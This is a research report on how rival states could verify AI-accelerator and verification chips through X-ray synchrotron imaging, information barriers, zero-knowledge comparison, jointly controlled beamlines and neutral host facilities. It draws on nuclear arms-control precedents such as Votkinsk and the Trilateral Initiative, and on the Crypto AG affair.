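The detector and the computers could be supplied in several copies, but the synchrotron could not. At a synchrotron, a measure that helps with authentication can make certification impossible. The optical splitter, for example, gives the inspector the raw data. Building the equipment jointly might reassure both sides about how it works, but they would still have to decide what information it may release.

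### Publishing the design of a small chip

The simplest solution is to inspect a chip whose design is public. Petrie and Aarne propose a "guarantee processor", a verification chip for AI accelerators. They want its design to be open source so that outsiders can audit it for backdoors. The inspector could then see the whole image and compare it with the published layout, and specialists anywhere could check that layout for trojans.

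A small chip made with an old process would also be much quicker to image. At the speed of the 2019 coarse scan, imaging a square millimetre at 500-nanometre resolution would take about two weeks. That resolution could be sharp enough for a chip with wires a micrometre or more wide, though the chip would be slow and could hold only a simple circuit. The image would still show how the foundry works, but an old process contains fewer valuable secrets.

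Connecting this chip to an accelerator is difficult when the accelerator's design remains secret. Petrie and Aarne think that building the monitor into the accelerator would give the best security and access to data, but this would need the manufacturer's help and could be hindered by proprietary designs. They estimate that, once the manufacturer starts work, accelerators with built-in monitors would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace the others in frontier AI development. They suggest confining the monitor to dedicated blocks on the chip and publishing only the design of those blocks. The inspector could then image only those blocks, but a trojan in the adjacent circuitry might still interfere with them.

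A separate monitor could be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing one in the path of the accelerator's data, perhaps by modifying the network interface, to check the accelerator's work without anyone having to trust its internal circuits. Both sides would then have to make sure that no data bypasses the monitor. They could do this with seals and physical inspection, which would reveal much less about the accelerator than an image of its wiring.

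### Putting an information barrier between the image and the inspector

If the design must stay secret, an information barrier could check the image and give the inspector only an agreed answer. The nuclear version is a closed instrument that measures a warhead and shows a green or red light. It might test for an attribute, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare the warhead with a template, which is a set of measurements recorded from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

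For a chip, an attribute might be that only the declared wires enter the module that holds the secret keys. This would be easier to check than the whole design, but the owner would know which parts of the chip went unchecked. Glaser and colleagues raise the same objection to attributes in warhead inspections, because once the two sides have fixed the thresholds, the inspected state knows which forms of cheating will go unnoticed. Comparing the chip with its full layout would leave less unchecked.

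The barrier contains electronics that somebody has to trust. Kowitt and colleagues avoided chips with hidden complexity by building their barrier from about 500 separate resistors, capacitors, transistors and other parts, all large enough to check one by one. The device counts neutrons that arrive within two agreed intervals and shows the total on a row of lights. Only 15 of the parts carry the raw signal. In a test, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium with very high statistical confidence (six standard deviations). However, the test objects were simple, and the team has not yet worked out how to authenticate the detector, the cables or the neutron source.

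Kowitt and colleagues chose this design because they think it is currently impossible to rule out hidden logic among millions of transistors with features of about 50 nanometres, which they describe as far too small for X-ray imaging. That is true of ordinary X-ray machines, but PSI had already reached a resolution of 19 nanometres on an intact chip. Fine scans are slow, which still supports their conclusion for any large chip.

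A barrier made of 500 parts could never reconstruct a chip from more than a million diffraction patterns and compare it with a layout. That takes a modern computer, which contains the kind of chips that the two sides distrust. Some commercial processors offer confidential computing, which shields a computation from outsiders. Harack considers it good enough for ordinary commercial secrets, but warns that its designers did not build it to resist the great powers. For more sensitive data, Harack proposes a secure data centre that both sides oversee.

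A chip inspection could use a single room of this kind. Each side would bring a computer with no outside connection and load it with the agreed comparison program. The owner would supply the raw data and the layout after both sides had checked the files' fingerprints against those recorded earlier. Each computer would display a one-word answer, and the owner would then destroy both machines. The inspector could rely on the answer from its own computer, and a single word could reveal very little of the design. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* uses a similar combination of isolated rooms and repeated computation to check AI workloads. Nobody seems to have tried it on chip images.

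Even if the only answers were "match" and "no match", an inspector that could submit its own layouts could work out the design by guessing one small region at a time. The computers should therefore accept only the layout whose fingerprint the owner deposited in advance, and the two sides should limit the number of questions. They would also have to agree on what happens after "no match", because the owner might have no way to clear itself except by showing the disputed region.

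A barrier of this kind can confirm that the chip matches a secret layout, but the layout could still contain a trojan. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) addresses this problem with a way for a designer to prove that a secret circuit does exactly what a public specification requires. The proof reveals only its own length and the number of logic gates in the circuit. The method has worked on arithmetic units and cryptographic components, which are far smaller than an AI accelerator. It also applies only to the design on file, so the inspector would still need evidence that the factory built that design.

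### Comparing two objects without making an image

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser and colleagues illustrate the idea with marbles. Suppose an owner wants to prove that two bags contain the same number of marbles without saying how many. The owner prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, secret number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. The inspector picks nine pairs and checks that their contents are equal. The owner then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and the inspector counts the marbles in both. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles, but the inspector can't tell from the totals what that number was.

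The same three researchers applied this principle to warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to an array of detectors, which would normally record a picture of its interior. To prevent this, the owner secretly preloads the detectors with the complement of the expected picture. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to the same total, and the inspector sees a uniform field. No picture of the warhead ever exists, so no information barrier is needed to protect it.

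The same arithmetic would apply to a chip imaged with X-rays. If a pixel should record 400 counts behind an unaltered chip, the owner preloads it with 600 to bring the total to about 1,000. Because radiation arrives at random, a count of 1,000 typically varies by its square root, about 32. If an altered chip lets through 500 counts instead of 400, the total is about 1,100, which exceeds the agreed 1,000 by roughly three times the usual variation.

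One such pixel is poor evidence of cheating. A pixel in a genuine item's image deviates that far about once in 600 measurements, so an array of several hundred pixels would often contain one, and the inspector has to look at the whole array. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2013) reports a simulation in which lead replaced the tungsten rings in a test object. The researchers set the test to raise a false alarm for 5 per cent of genuine objects. With 60 to 65 detectors, it missed the substitution less than 1 per cent of the time.

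The preload also has to contain the right amount of random noise. If the owner loaded exactly 600 counts every time, only the 400 counts from the chip would vary, so the total would fluctuate by about 20 instead of 32. A pixel with an expected count of 100 and a preload of exactly 900 would fluctuate by only 10. Both pixels would average 1,000 counts, but an inspector who repeated the measurement could work out the secret counts from the size of the fluctuations. After 200 repeats, the estimates would typically be within about 10 per cent of the true values.

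The solution is to let the preload vary in the same way as the radiation. The preload's variance, the square of its typical fluctuation, is then 600. The chip's 400 counts add a variance of 400, for a total of 1,000 in every pixel, whatever the chip looks like. The owner can create this preload by exposing the detector to the beam, with no chip in the way, for 60 per cent of the time needed to reach 1,000 counts.

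An owner whose altered chip adds 500 counts could try to cheat by preloading another 500 to reach the expected 1,000. To guard against this, the inspector also measures a reference chip known to be good. The owner has to prepare a preload for each chip, and the inspector decides at the last moment which preload goes with which chip. If the false preload ends up with the reference chip, the total is 900 instead of 1,000.

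With two chips, a cheating owner has about an even chance of a lucky assignment, and larger groups reduce that chance. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) considers a group of ten items, nine of them fake. If a wrong pairing has a 10 per cent chance of passing the test, the owner escapes detection 19 per cent of the time. Three independent rounds would bring this below 1 per cent.

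### What the experiments have achieved

Philippe and colleagues also carried out the first experiment, using aluminium and steel cubes about five centimetres wide in place of a warhead. Their seven detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The tubes need no electronics while recording, and the owner can preload them with bubbles.

The correct arrangement of cubes gave a result consistent with the uniform total. The test clearly exposed three false arrangements, in which the team had swapped the two sides, added a steel cube or removed one. The result was less clear when an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, because a genuine object would deviate that much in about one of every 77 tests. The researchers recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small.

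Other teams have tried different ways of hiding the measurement. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019), the beam passes through both the object and a filter whose composition the owner keeps secret, so the inspector can learn at most about the two combined. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025), the team instead counts neutrons from two items through a patterned mask, and a count outside agreed limits shows that the items differ. Over twenty laboratory trials, the alarm rates for both matching and mismatched items were broadly what the team needed for a workable inspection.

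These experiments show that objects centimetres across can be physically compared without an image. No one appears to have published a demonstration on a computer chip, with X-rays or any other beam.

### Obstacles to using the method on chips

Alignment would be much harder. In a review of the warhead proposal, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues warn that if an object is slightly out of place, its edges show up as excess counts on one side and missing counts on the other. On a chip, for example, a pixel just inside a wire might be expected to record 400 counts and its neighbour outside 800. The owner would preload them with 600 and 200, so that both total 1,000. If the chip shifts by half a pixel, both record 600, and the totals become 1,200 and 800. With pixels 20 nanometres wide, an error of 10 nanometres would outline the wires even on an honest chip.

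Marleau and colleagues suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts them, which would hide the location of any difference. For a chip, a computer that both sides trust would have to shuffle the pixels. The inspector would still see that something differed, but not whether it was a trojan or a slight shift.

Chips of the same design also differ, because the roughness and flaws that Levi and Aeppli saw are normal products of manufacturing and never fall in exactly the same places on two chips. The warhead protocol lets the two sides agree on tolerances for these differences. For chips, the tolerance would have to be wide enough to allow rough edges but narrow enough to reveal one added wire, and some trojans change the visible structure even less than that. Longer exposures would reduce random noise but make the natural differences between chips clearer.

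Simply counting the X-rays that pass through a chip might not work anyway, because at the energy used in the PSI experiments, copper 50 nanometres thick absorbs only about half a per cent of the beam. Detecting its absence reliably would require around a million counts per pixel, a thousand times as many as in the example above. Ptychography is more sensitive because it uses how the wires scatter and delay the X-rays. But the owner would then have to preload over a million diffraction patterns, each dependent on the chip's exact position and the state of the beam. The detector would also be electronic, which would bring back the problem of hidden circuits that the bubble tubes avoid.

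A secret filter would be no easier to adapt. A flat image adds the filter and the chip together, but three-dimensional imaging separates them by depth. The inspector could therefore remove a filter above the chip from the image as easily as it isolates one layer of wiring.

A fault could expose the owner's design. Marleau and colleagues point out that if the beam never switched on, the detectors would contain only the preload, which is the complement of the secret picture. An inspector that ran the synchrotron could therefore obtain the design by staging a breakdown. The owner would need its own monitor on the beam and the right to erase the detector after a fault, but it could also use that right to erase evidence of a trojan.

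The reference chip is the hardest requirement to meet. Glaser said of the warhead method, in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013), that "you just need to know that one warhead is good". Inspectors could choose a warhead from a deployed missile, because a state is unlikely to rely on dummies for its defence. Marleau and colleagues note that without such a reference, a set of identical objects could all be empty containers. Deployment provides no similar assurance about a chip, because a verification chip in daily use is where an owner would want a trojan. If the trojan is in the design, every copy will contain it and they will all match.

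In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the need for a matching reference by training a neural network on simulated warheads. A similar network for chips would have to recognise trojans that nobody had thought to include in the training examples.

Zero-knowledge comparison might still help to find individual chips that a factory had altered, or to confirm that later deliveries match a chip already in joint custody. Either use would first require a source that both sides trusted to supply at least one chip. If that source could produce enough chips, the two sides could simply buy all their verification chips there.

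## Facilities that rivals run together

If neither state trusts a synchrotron that the other runs, they could run one together. They might share only the cost and leave operations to the facility's managers. They might also share the staff, so that each state has its own scientists in the building. Or they might share control, so that no scan can run and no result can leave the facility without both states' consent.

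Rivals can share a facility's funding, staff or control, but only shared control directly affects the integrity of the scans. A state that pays half the bills still gets a report written by people who could have swapped the chip. Sharing staff is better, because a visiting scientist might notice that the stage had moved to the wrong place. But that scientist can't stop the scan and may be away when somebody edits the files. Under shared control, a forger has to deceive people who are standing next to the machine and can switch it off.

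Shared control gives each side a veto, which an owner hiding a trojan could use to prevent the inspection from producing any result. It also does little for confidentiality, since it brings the inspector's staff closer to the owner's design. Unless the design was public, the owner would still want an information barrier.

### How two states could control one beamline

No one appears to have published a plan for a jointly controlled beamline, but one might be modeled on arms control equipment. The states could share just the end of the beamline, where the stage, detector and computers are, because most of the equipment that could produce a false image is there. The operators of the electron ring, which supplies many beamlines at once, could cut off the X-rays or make the beam unsteady, but they could hardly produce a false image of a circuit that way. Sharing only the end of the beamline would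 be far cheaper than building a new synchrotron.

Both sides would first have to agree on a design. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes how two states could do this for an instrument that measures warheads. The states develop it jointly, and neither may include a "black box", a part that the other does not fully understand. The inspected state then checks several finished copies for leaks of secret information. The inspector randomly picks one of these copies to use and at least one more to take home and test however it likes. The remaining copies go into storage under joint seal.

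Two rival states sharing a beamline would each want to take home copies of its equipment to examine. Suppose they buy ten detectors and assign them by drawing lots. One detector goes into the beamline, each state takes three home, and the last three stay under seal as spares. If one state had secretly doctored two of the ten, the other would have a 53 per cent chance of taking home at least one of them. There would be a 13 per cent chance that a doctored detector ended up in the beamline while the other state examined only clean ones, and doctoring more or fewer than two would not raise that chance.

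These figures assume that the examiners would recognise a doctored detector. They would have a good chance, because they could destroy a spare copy to check it, stripping its chips layer by layer under an electron microscope. This would not require a second trusted synchrotron. Both sides would also have to guard the chosen detector from the draw until the scan. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive if taken too far, and their procedure assumes that both states are committed to the agreement. Buying tens of large mirrors and other costly parts would be impractical, so those would have to be tested in place with a reference object.

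Random selection can expose a part that differs from the agreed design, but not a weakness in the design itself. For verification chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recommend in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that designers from each side justify every choice to the other, which would make it harder to slip in a subtle flaw. As a warning, they mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. If the states can't collaborate that closely, each bloc could make its own version of a component, and the device would lock whenever the two outputs differed.

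The beamline's data recorders would be good candidates for duplication. An optical splitter could send the same data to two computers, one from each state. The computers would compare fingerprints of every pattern and stop the scan at any mismatch.

The daily routine would be simpler to arrange. The shielded room around the chip could have two locks, and opening the beam shutter could require a key from each side. Every shift would include people from both states, who would sign a shared log of stage positions, exposures and door openings. If the chip were secret, its owner would probably insist that the inspector's recorder never leave the building.

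### The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk

The nearest thing to such a facility stood outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. The Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. The factory could still make the SS-25, a larger missile that the treaty allowed, and American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. Thirty American inspectors therefore lived at the factory gate, where they had the right to X-ray departing railcars with a machine called CargoScan.

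The Americans supplied and operated the scanner, but under strict limits. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the United States and Soviet Union signed in December 1989, allowed the Americans to image only the missile's second stage and a short margin at either end. Within that area they could record only the upper and lower edges, leaving out a band 139 centimetres wide through the middle of the missile. Each pixel covered 7.2 millimetres, which was enough to measure the stage but not to study the details of its construction.

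Several rules gave the Soviet side a hand in each scan:

- The Americans could not switch the machine on, even for a test, without telling the Soviet side first. Soviet staff could use their own equipment to measure the strength of the X-rays and to confirm when the beam went on and off.
- Soviet staff marked the boundaries of the permitted area on the railcar and attached small radiation detectors inside and outside it. Between scans, the detectors stayed in a tamper-resistant container under the control of both sides.
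- If the image covered more than the permitted area, the inspectors had to erase it while the Soviet side watched, and then scan again.
- The images stayed in storage at the gate. An inspector and a Soviet escort signed each of two paper copies.

The memorandum also covered breakdowns. If the scanner failed and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan. But if the Soviet side or events outside anyone's control had caused the fault, the railcar had to wait for the repair. So neither side could gain by sabotaging the machine, provided they agreed on the cause. A chip inspection could adopt the same principle, although finding the cause of a blurred X-ray image might take much longer than four hours.

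For other inspections under the treaty, the United States and Soviet Union agreed on a simple form of equipment selection. The inspecting side brought three radiation detectors into the country. The inspected side chose one to buy and had 30 days to study it before deciding whether to allow the other two. It could also partly dismantle those two in front of the inspectors, who could then test that they still worked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that the detectors distinguished SS-25 missiles from SS-20s by their neutrons, because the SS-25 carried one warhead and the SS-20 carried three.

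Despite this preparation, the first attempt to use CargoScan ended in a diplomatic dispute. Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, equipment and operating procedures before scanning could begin, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans declared the scanner ready in February 1990, but the Soviet side disagreed and raised concerns about how the machine stored images on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and safety. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that Soviet officials also worried about the effect of X-rays on the missile's solid fuel and the design details the images might reveal.

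On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory, and the Americans asked to scan it. The two sides agreed to move it to a nearby building, where they watched it together for more than a week. The factory faced fines for late delivery, which the Soviets said had reached 27,000 dollars. On 9 March the Soviets announced that the railcar would leave. They opened the canister so the inspectors could look inside, and Lifflander writes that the missile appeared to be an SS-25. Two more railcars left the same day without being scanned.

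The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to the Soviet foreign minister. A team of experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could do under the memorandum. The machine was scanning railcars by the end of March, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. The American site commander had declared that the Soviet side was denying the United States its treaty rights, but Lifflander reports that Washington classed the incident as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

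Votkinsk is good evidence that rivals can jointly manage an X-ray machine at a secret site. It also shows how a state can delay an inspection by disputing whether the equipment is ready, so a chip agreement would need a deadline and an objective acceptance test. Votkinsk was easier in two respects. First, when the scan did not happen, inspectors could settle the question by opening the canister. The closest equivalent for a chip is to take apart another chip of the same design, which might not contain the same trojan. Second, inspectors at Votkinsk needed only a coarse image, which did not reveal the missile's design, whereas a chip inspection would need the fine detail that the owner wants to hide. One pixel at Votkinsk was about 380,000 times as wide as the finest detail in the 2019 images of an intact chip.

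### Instruments that states built together

Britain and Norway, which began collaborating in 2007, have tried to build an inspection instrument jointly from the start. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes the result, a battery-powered information barrier made from standard electronic components. It measures gamma rays from a piece of plutonium and reports only whether the ratio of two isotopes meets an agreed threshold for weapons-grade material. The team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, then improved the analysis and tested the device again in 2014. They wrote the program twice, once in a high-level language and once in a language close to the processor's instructions, to find out which would be easier to authenticate.

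The device worked in the laboratory, but its makers call it a research tool and say several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection. One unsolved problem was how to interpret its result when the object was unknown. The partners were allies, and they deliberately avoided sharing warhead secrets because Norway has no nuclear weapons. Two rivals with secret chips would find it harder to agree on a design.

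An exercise in 2010 revealed a different weakness. British staff played an imaginary nuclear state and Norwegians played the inspectors. According to a UK government presentation (2012), the British side supplied and operated the equipment and agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection, but refused to hand over building plans or explain how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors therefore could not judge whether the seals would hold or whether something in the room might cause a false reading. Safety rules also restricted them more than they had expected.

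A jointly built detector at a synchrotron is of limited use if only one state understands the rest of the beamline, so both would need the plans for all of it. Both states would also need a say in the safety procedures, because if only one employed the radiation safety officers, it could use genuine rules to keep the other's staff away from the equipment.

The Trilateral Initiative came closer to the situation of two rivals. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a way for the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning its secret properties. They held 98 joint events, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an IAEA symposium paper in which Shea gives an insider's account as the former head of the IAEA office responsible. The participants settled on an information barrier that would check for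 plutonium, its isotopes and a minimum mass. They reached agreement partly because they did not try to prove that any item had come from a warhead.

Shea writes that Russia and the United States were close to a model agreement by November 2001, and the joint working group later reported that it had found no technical obstacle. But the governments of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin were less interested than their predecessors, and the project ended in 2002. Engineers demonstrated a prototype of the instrument in 2009.

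The politics failed, but the engineering was also unfinished. Participants thought the plants for converting the plutonium would have to follow architectural plans that all sides had agreed, but they never began to discuss specific agreements on those plans. For a shared beamline, the corresponding talks would cover the building, safety systems and staff. Neither initiative had to settle these matters for a permanent facility.

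### Shared laboratories for open science

SESAME, a synchrotron in Jordan that opened in 2017, already belongs to states that are hostile to each other. Its members include Iran, Israel, Turkey, Cyprus and the Palestinian Authority. Its founders hoped that scientific work would improve relations between countries that often distrust one another, according to Physics Today's *SESAME opens as a scientific beacon in the Middle East* (2017). Iran does not recognise Israel, and Middle East Eye reported that assassins killed, before the facility opened, two Iranian scientists who worked on the project.

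SESAME has survived worse since then. When its council met in France in May 2026, ESRF (2026), the European synchrotron that hosted the meeting, still listed both Iran and Israel as members. Less than three weeks later, the Jordan Times article *Israel army says struck and dismantled 'strategic defence systems' in Iran* (2026) reported Israeli attacks on Iranian defences.

This is encouraging for shared ownership, but it is weak evidence about shared control. SESAME can operate despite hostility among its members because they have to agree on very little. Its scientists do open research, and Israelis can run an experiment without an Iranian key holder. If they needed one, the war would very probably have halted the experiments.

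Russia's experience after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is less encouraging. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024, though it kept a separate agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow. The European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, suspended its cooperation with Russian institutions in 2022, even though Russia had paid about a quarter of the construction costs. A state that relied on a jointly funded synchrotron to inspect a rival's chips could also lose access if relations collapsed, while its rival kept the machine.

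### When relations break down

Shared control would not solve this problem, and might make it worse. If each side can stop the machine, one of them will probably stop it during a crisis, when both governments most want to know whether they can trust each other's chips. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018) reported that in December 2018 Russia refused to let the United States inspect a new cruise missile that Washington said broke the INF Treaty. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

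One reply is that a closed facility is less dangerous than a dishonest one. If a joint beamline stops, both governments know they have no new results, whereas a rival running the beamline alone can keep issuing false ones. As with a failed scan, the two sides could also agree in advance on what a stoppage means for the chips, depending on which side caused it. These rules would work only if both sides still cared about the agreement, but no inspection method can keep a state in an agreement it has decided to leave.

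Joint arrangements have also worked better than the end of the INF Treaty suggests. The American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk for thirteen years, through the scanner dispute and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems that Washington and Moscow used to verify their treaties with each other. Those systems grew out of weaker ones, and the two states accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range missiles, where more was at stake. A joint beamline could likewise start with ordinary commercial chips that contain no secrets, so that the crews settle their procedures before a disputed chip arrives.

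The state hosting the beamline could still seize it if relations broke down. That state could not easily rewrite earlier results if the other side had taken home signed fingerprints of the data, but it could seize any raw data still in the building, including images of its rival's chips. The owner of a secret chip would therefore want the raw data destroyed soon after each inspection, while the inspector would want to keep them in case of a later dispute. They could compromise by keeping the data for a fixed period, encrypted so that reading them required a key from each side.

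States might also prefer to hand the task to an international organisation. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with more members, inspectors from an international institution did the work in 47 per cent of cases. They explain that two states can manage mutual inspections, but hundreds of them would be difficult to coordinate.

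Judging by the 95 per cent figure, two rivals would probably begin by dealing with each other directly. The figure is not evidence that mutual inspection works better, or that states like to operate machines together, because states can inspect each other without sharing equipment. For an AI treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation with its own inspectors, but note that it might struggle to hire them because senior machine learning engineers can earn several times an arms inspector's salary.

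Aarne and Petrie also expect that states would eventually need an international body if they relied on verification chips. It would agree on a trusted design, oversee production, keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, and decide which chips were powerful enough to need oversight. National intelligence agencies would look for violations and report them to the body. A shared beamline would fit the body's task of overseeing production, though Aarne and Petrie do not propose that it run a synchrotron.

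International staff could hold a third key. If any two of the three keys were enough to release a result, neither rival could suppress an unwelcome finding alone. The owner would keep its veto over starting a scan, because it would hardly let the inspector and an international official outvote it and image a secret chip. The third key would therefore matter only once the data existed.

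## Facilities in neutral countries

Even if an international official held a third key, the state hosting the beamline could still seize it. Rivals could avoid that danger by taking their chips to a synchrotron in a neutral country, where neither of them employs the staff or controls the police. But "neutral" can describe a country's legal status, its interests, its independence or its ability to keep out spies, and a country may be neutral in one of these ways but not the others.

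### Four meanings of "neutral"

The European powers recognised Switzerland's permanent neutrality in 1815. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a neutral state must stay out of wars between other states and keep their troops off its territory. If it restricts private arms exports to the warring states, it must treat both sides alike. These legal duties mostly concern war, so they barely govern how a Swiss laboratory should treat two states that are at peace and want a chip inspected.

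A host country with no stake in the outcome gains nothing by finding or missing a trojan, but even a neutral country can have indirect interests. If it buys its AI accelerators from one of the rivals, it has a reason not to embarrass its supplier. If it has its own chip industry, it might want to keep a copy of the images.

Independence means neither rival can pressure the host by withholding spare parts, software, trade or military protection. Resistance to infiltration means the host can keep both sides' intelligence services out of its workforce and computers. This is a separate requirement because a laboratory with no interest in the result and no dependence on either rival can still employ a spy.

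The rival states need a host country that has no stake in the result, is independent of both of them and can resist infiltration. Legal neutrality guarantees none of these, though it helps a little with independence, because a permanently neutral state stays out of military alliances and so doesn't face requests from allies, which are hard to refuse.

Geography limits the choice of a neutral facility. Gabriel Aeppli told IEEE Spectrum's Samuel Moore in October 2019 that every region with major foundries has a national laboratory with a synchrotron. Levi and Aeppli later said that most of the X-ray sources powerful enough for their method are close to where companies design advanced chips. They considered this convenient, and it is for a company checking its own products. It is a drawback for two rival states, because the countries with the best machines tend to be the ones with the most to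 gain from seeing inside the chip.

### The candidates

When the Swiss Light Source reopened after its upgrade, only four other light sources used the same generation of technology, according to *A bright light for Switzerland* from the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI): the American machine at Argonne, the European one in Grenoble, MAX IV in Sweden and Sirius in Brazil. China now has one too. An older synchrotron could also image chips, though more slowly, since PSI took its 2019 images before the upgrade. But the newer machines in Switzerland, Sweden and Brazil are the obvious places to start.

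**Switzerland.** The Swiss Light Source has the best published record of imaging intact chips. *Initial User Operation of SLS 2.0*, by Armborst, Aiba and colleagues, reports that electrons were circulating in the rebuilt ring in January 2025 and that by December twelve experimental beamlines were receiving X-rays, five of them for outside users' experiments. The Paul Scherrer Institute expected most beamlines to be serving users by autumn 2026 and promised that some would become up to 1,000 times more brilliant.

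The beamline that images chips, cSAXS, has been slower to benefit. At the end of 2025 it still used an undulator (a row of magnets that makes electrons wiggle and emit X-rays) from the old ring, and the delay to its mirrors has held it back further. The Paul Scherrer Institute still invites proposals, but will grant time only for experiments the beamline can do.

The restart also shows roughly how often an honest facility breaks down. In November and December 2025 the beam was available for 97.3 per cent of the scheduled time. Failures came 29.6 hours apart on average, and recovering from each took a little under an hour. If they came at random, a 60-hour scan would have had about two, and only one scan in eight would have finished without any. In July the average gap was ten hours, largely because of a faulty Ethernet connector in a beamline's safety system. Inspectors should therefore expect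 interruptions even at the best-run laboratory and agree in advance on how to resume a scan.

PSI is fairly independent of suppliers. It builds many of its own instruments, including a fast shutter that Holler describes as a response to the stronger X-rays, and the Swiss detector company Dectris began as a PSI spin-off. However, few outsiders fully understand equipment that PSI builds itself. PSI's computers also depend on foreign processors, because Switzerland does not make advanced ones. A Chinese government might also point out that PSI developed its chip imaging with an American university.

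**Brazil.** *Status of SIRIUS Operation* (Liu, 2026) reports that Sirius, near Campinas, has a ring 518 metres round and was built with the small, tightly focused electron beam that coherent imaging needs. It has served outside users since 2023. Two of its beamlines, Carnaúba and Cateretê, offer ptychography, according to CNPEM, the research centre that runs Sirius. CNPEM's *Tatu Beamline Begins Commissioning Phase* (2026) describes the first of ten further beamlines, but that one uses terahertz radiation and would not help with chips. Sirius does not appear to have published a three-dimensional image of an intact chip as sharp as PSI's, so it would first have to demonstrate its imaging on test samples.

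Researchers normally apply to Sirius during fixed periods, one of which ran from 25 August to 15 September 2026. In an earlier call, only two beamlines accepted proposals continuously, and neither was a ptychography beamline. An inspector who suspects a trojan can't wait months for a committee of scientists to review a proposal, so the two governments would have to reserve time by agreement, at Sirius or anywhere else.

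Brazil has ties to both of the states most likely to need inspections. It belongs to the BRICS group with China, its largest trading partner, and is party to a mutual defence treaty with the United States. These ties may balance, but they also give both states a way to apply pressure. In 2025 the United States imposed tariffs of 50 per cent on many Brazilian goods, partly in protest at the prosecution of a former president, and it might do the same over a chip inspection.

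MAX IV, in Lund, Sweden, was the first synchrotron of the newest generation, and Levi and Aeppli credit it with pioneering a hundredfold increase in brilliance. MAX IV's *FAQ* lists two relevant beamlines. SoftiMAX offers ptychography, but with low-energy X-rays that would hardly get through a chip's silicon base. NanoMAX uses higher energies, and *Nano-focused X-rays aid integrated circuit development* describes its use in studying how electric current damages the copper wires in chips. Tarawneh (2026) expects the laboratory to install the X-ray sources for a new three-dimensional imaging beamline in summer 2027.

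Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, after two centuries outside military alliances. The staff and machine at its synchrotron laboratory stayed the same, but China or Russia would now be sending its chips to an ally of the United States. Sweden might still be acceptable to a pair of rivals such as India and China. A country's neutrality therefore depends on which states are inspecting each other's chips, and it can end well within the working life of a synchrotron, which was 24 years for the original Swiss ring.

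### Crypto AG

Switzerland's reputation for neutrality has already served as cover for a large intelligence operation. Crypto AG, a company near Zug, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, which used them to protect diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. They had it sell many customers machines with weakened encryption so that the two agencies' countries could read the messages. The BND sold its share in the 1990s, and the CIA kept its share until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the operation in February 2020.

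Most of the employees did not know about the company's secret owners or its weakened encryption. Iran arrested one salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying, though he did not know who owned the company. Some engineers noticed that the encryption was weaker than it should have been, but managers who knew the secret deflected their questions. A visitor could therefore have interviewed nearly all the staff and been wrongly reassured.

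A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that the country's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company was exporting machines with weak encryption. The cabinet learned of this only in 2019. A host government could therefore promise in good faith that its laboratory had not been compromised while its own intelligence service knew otherwise.

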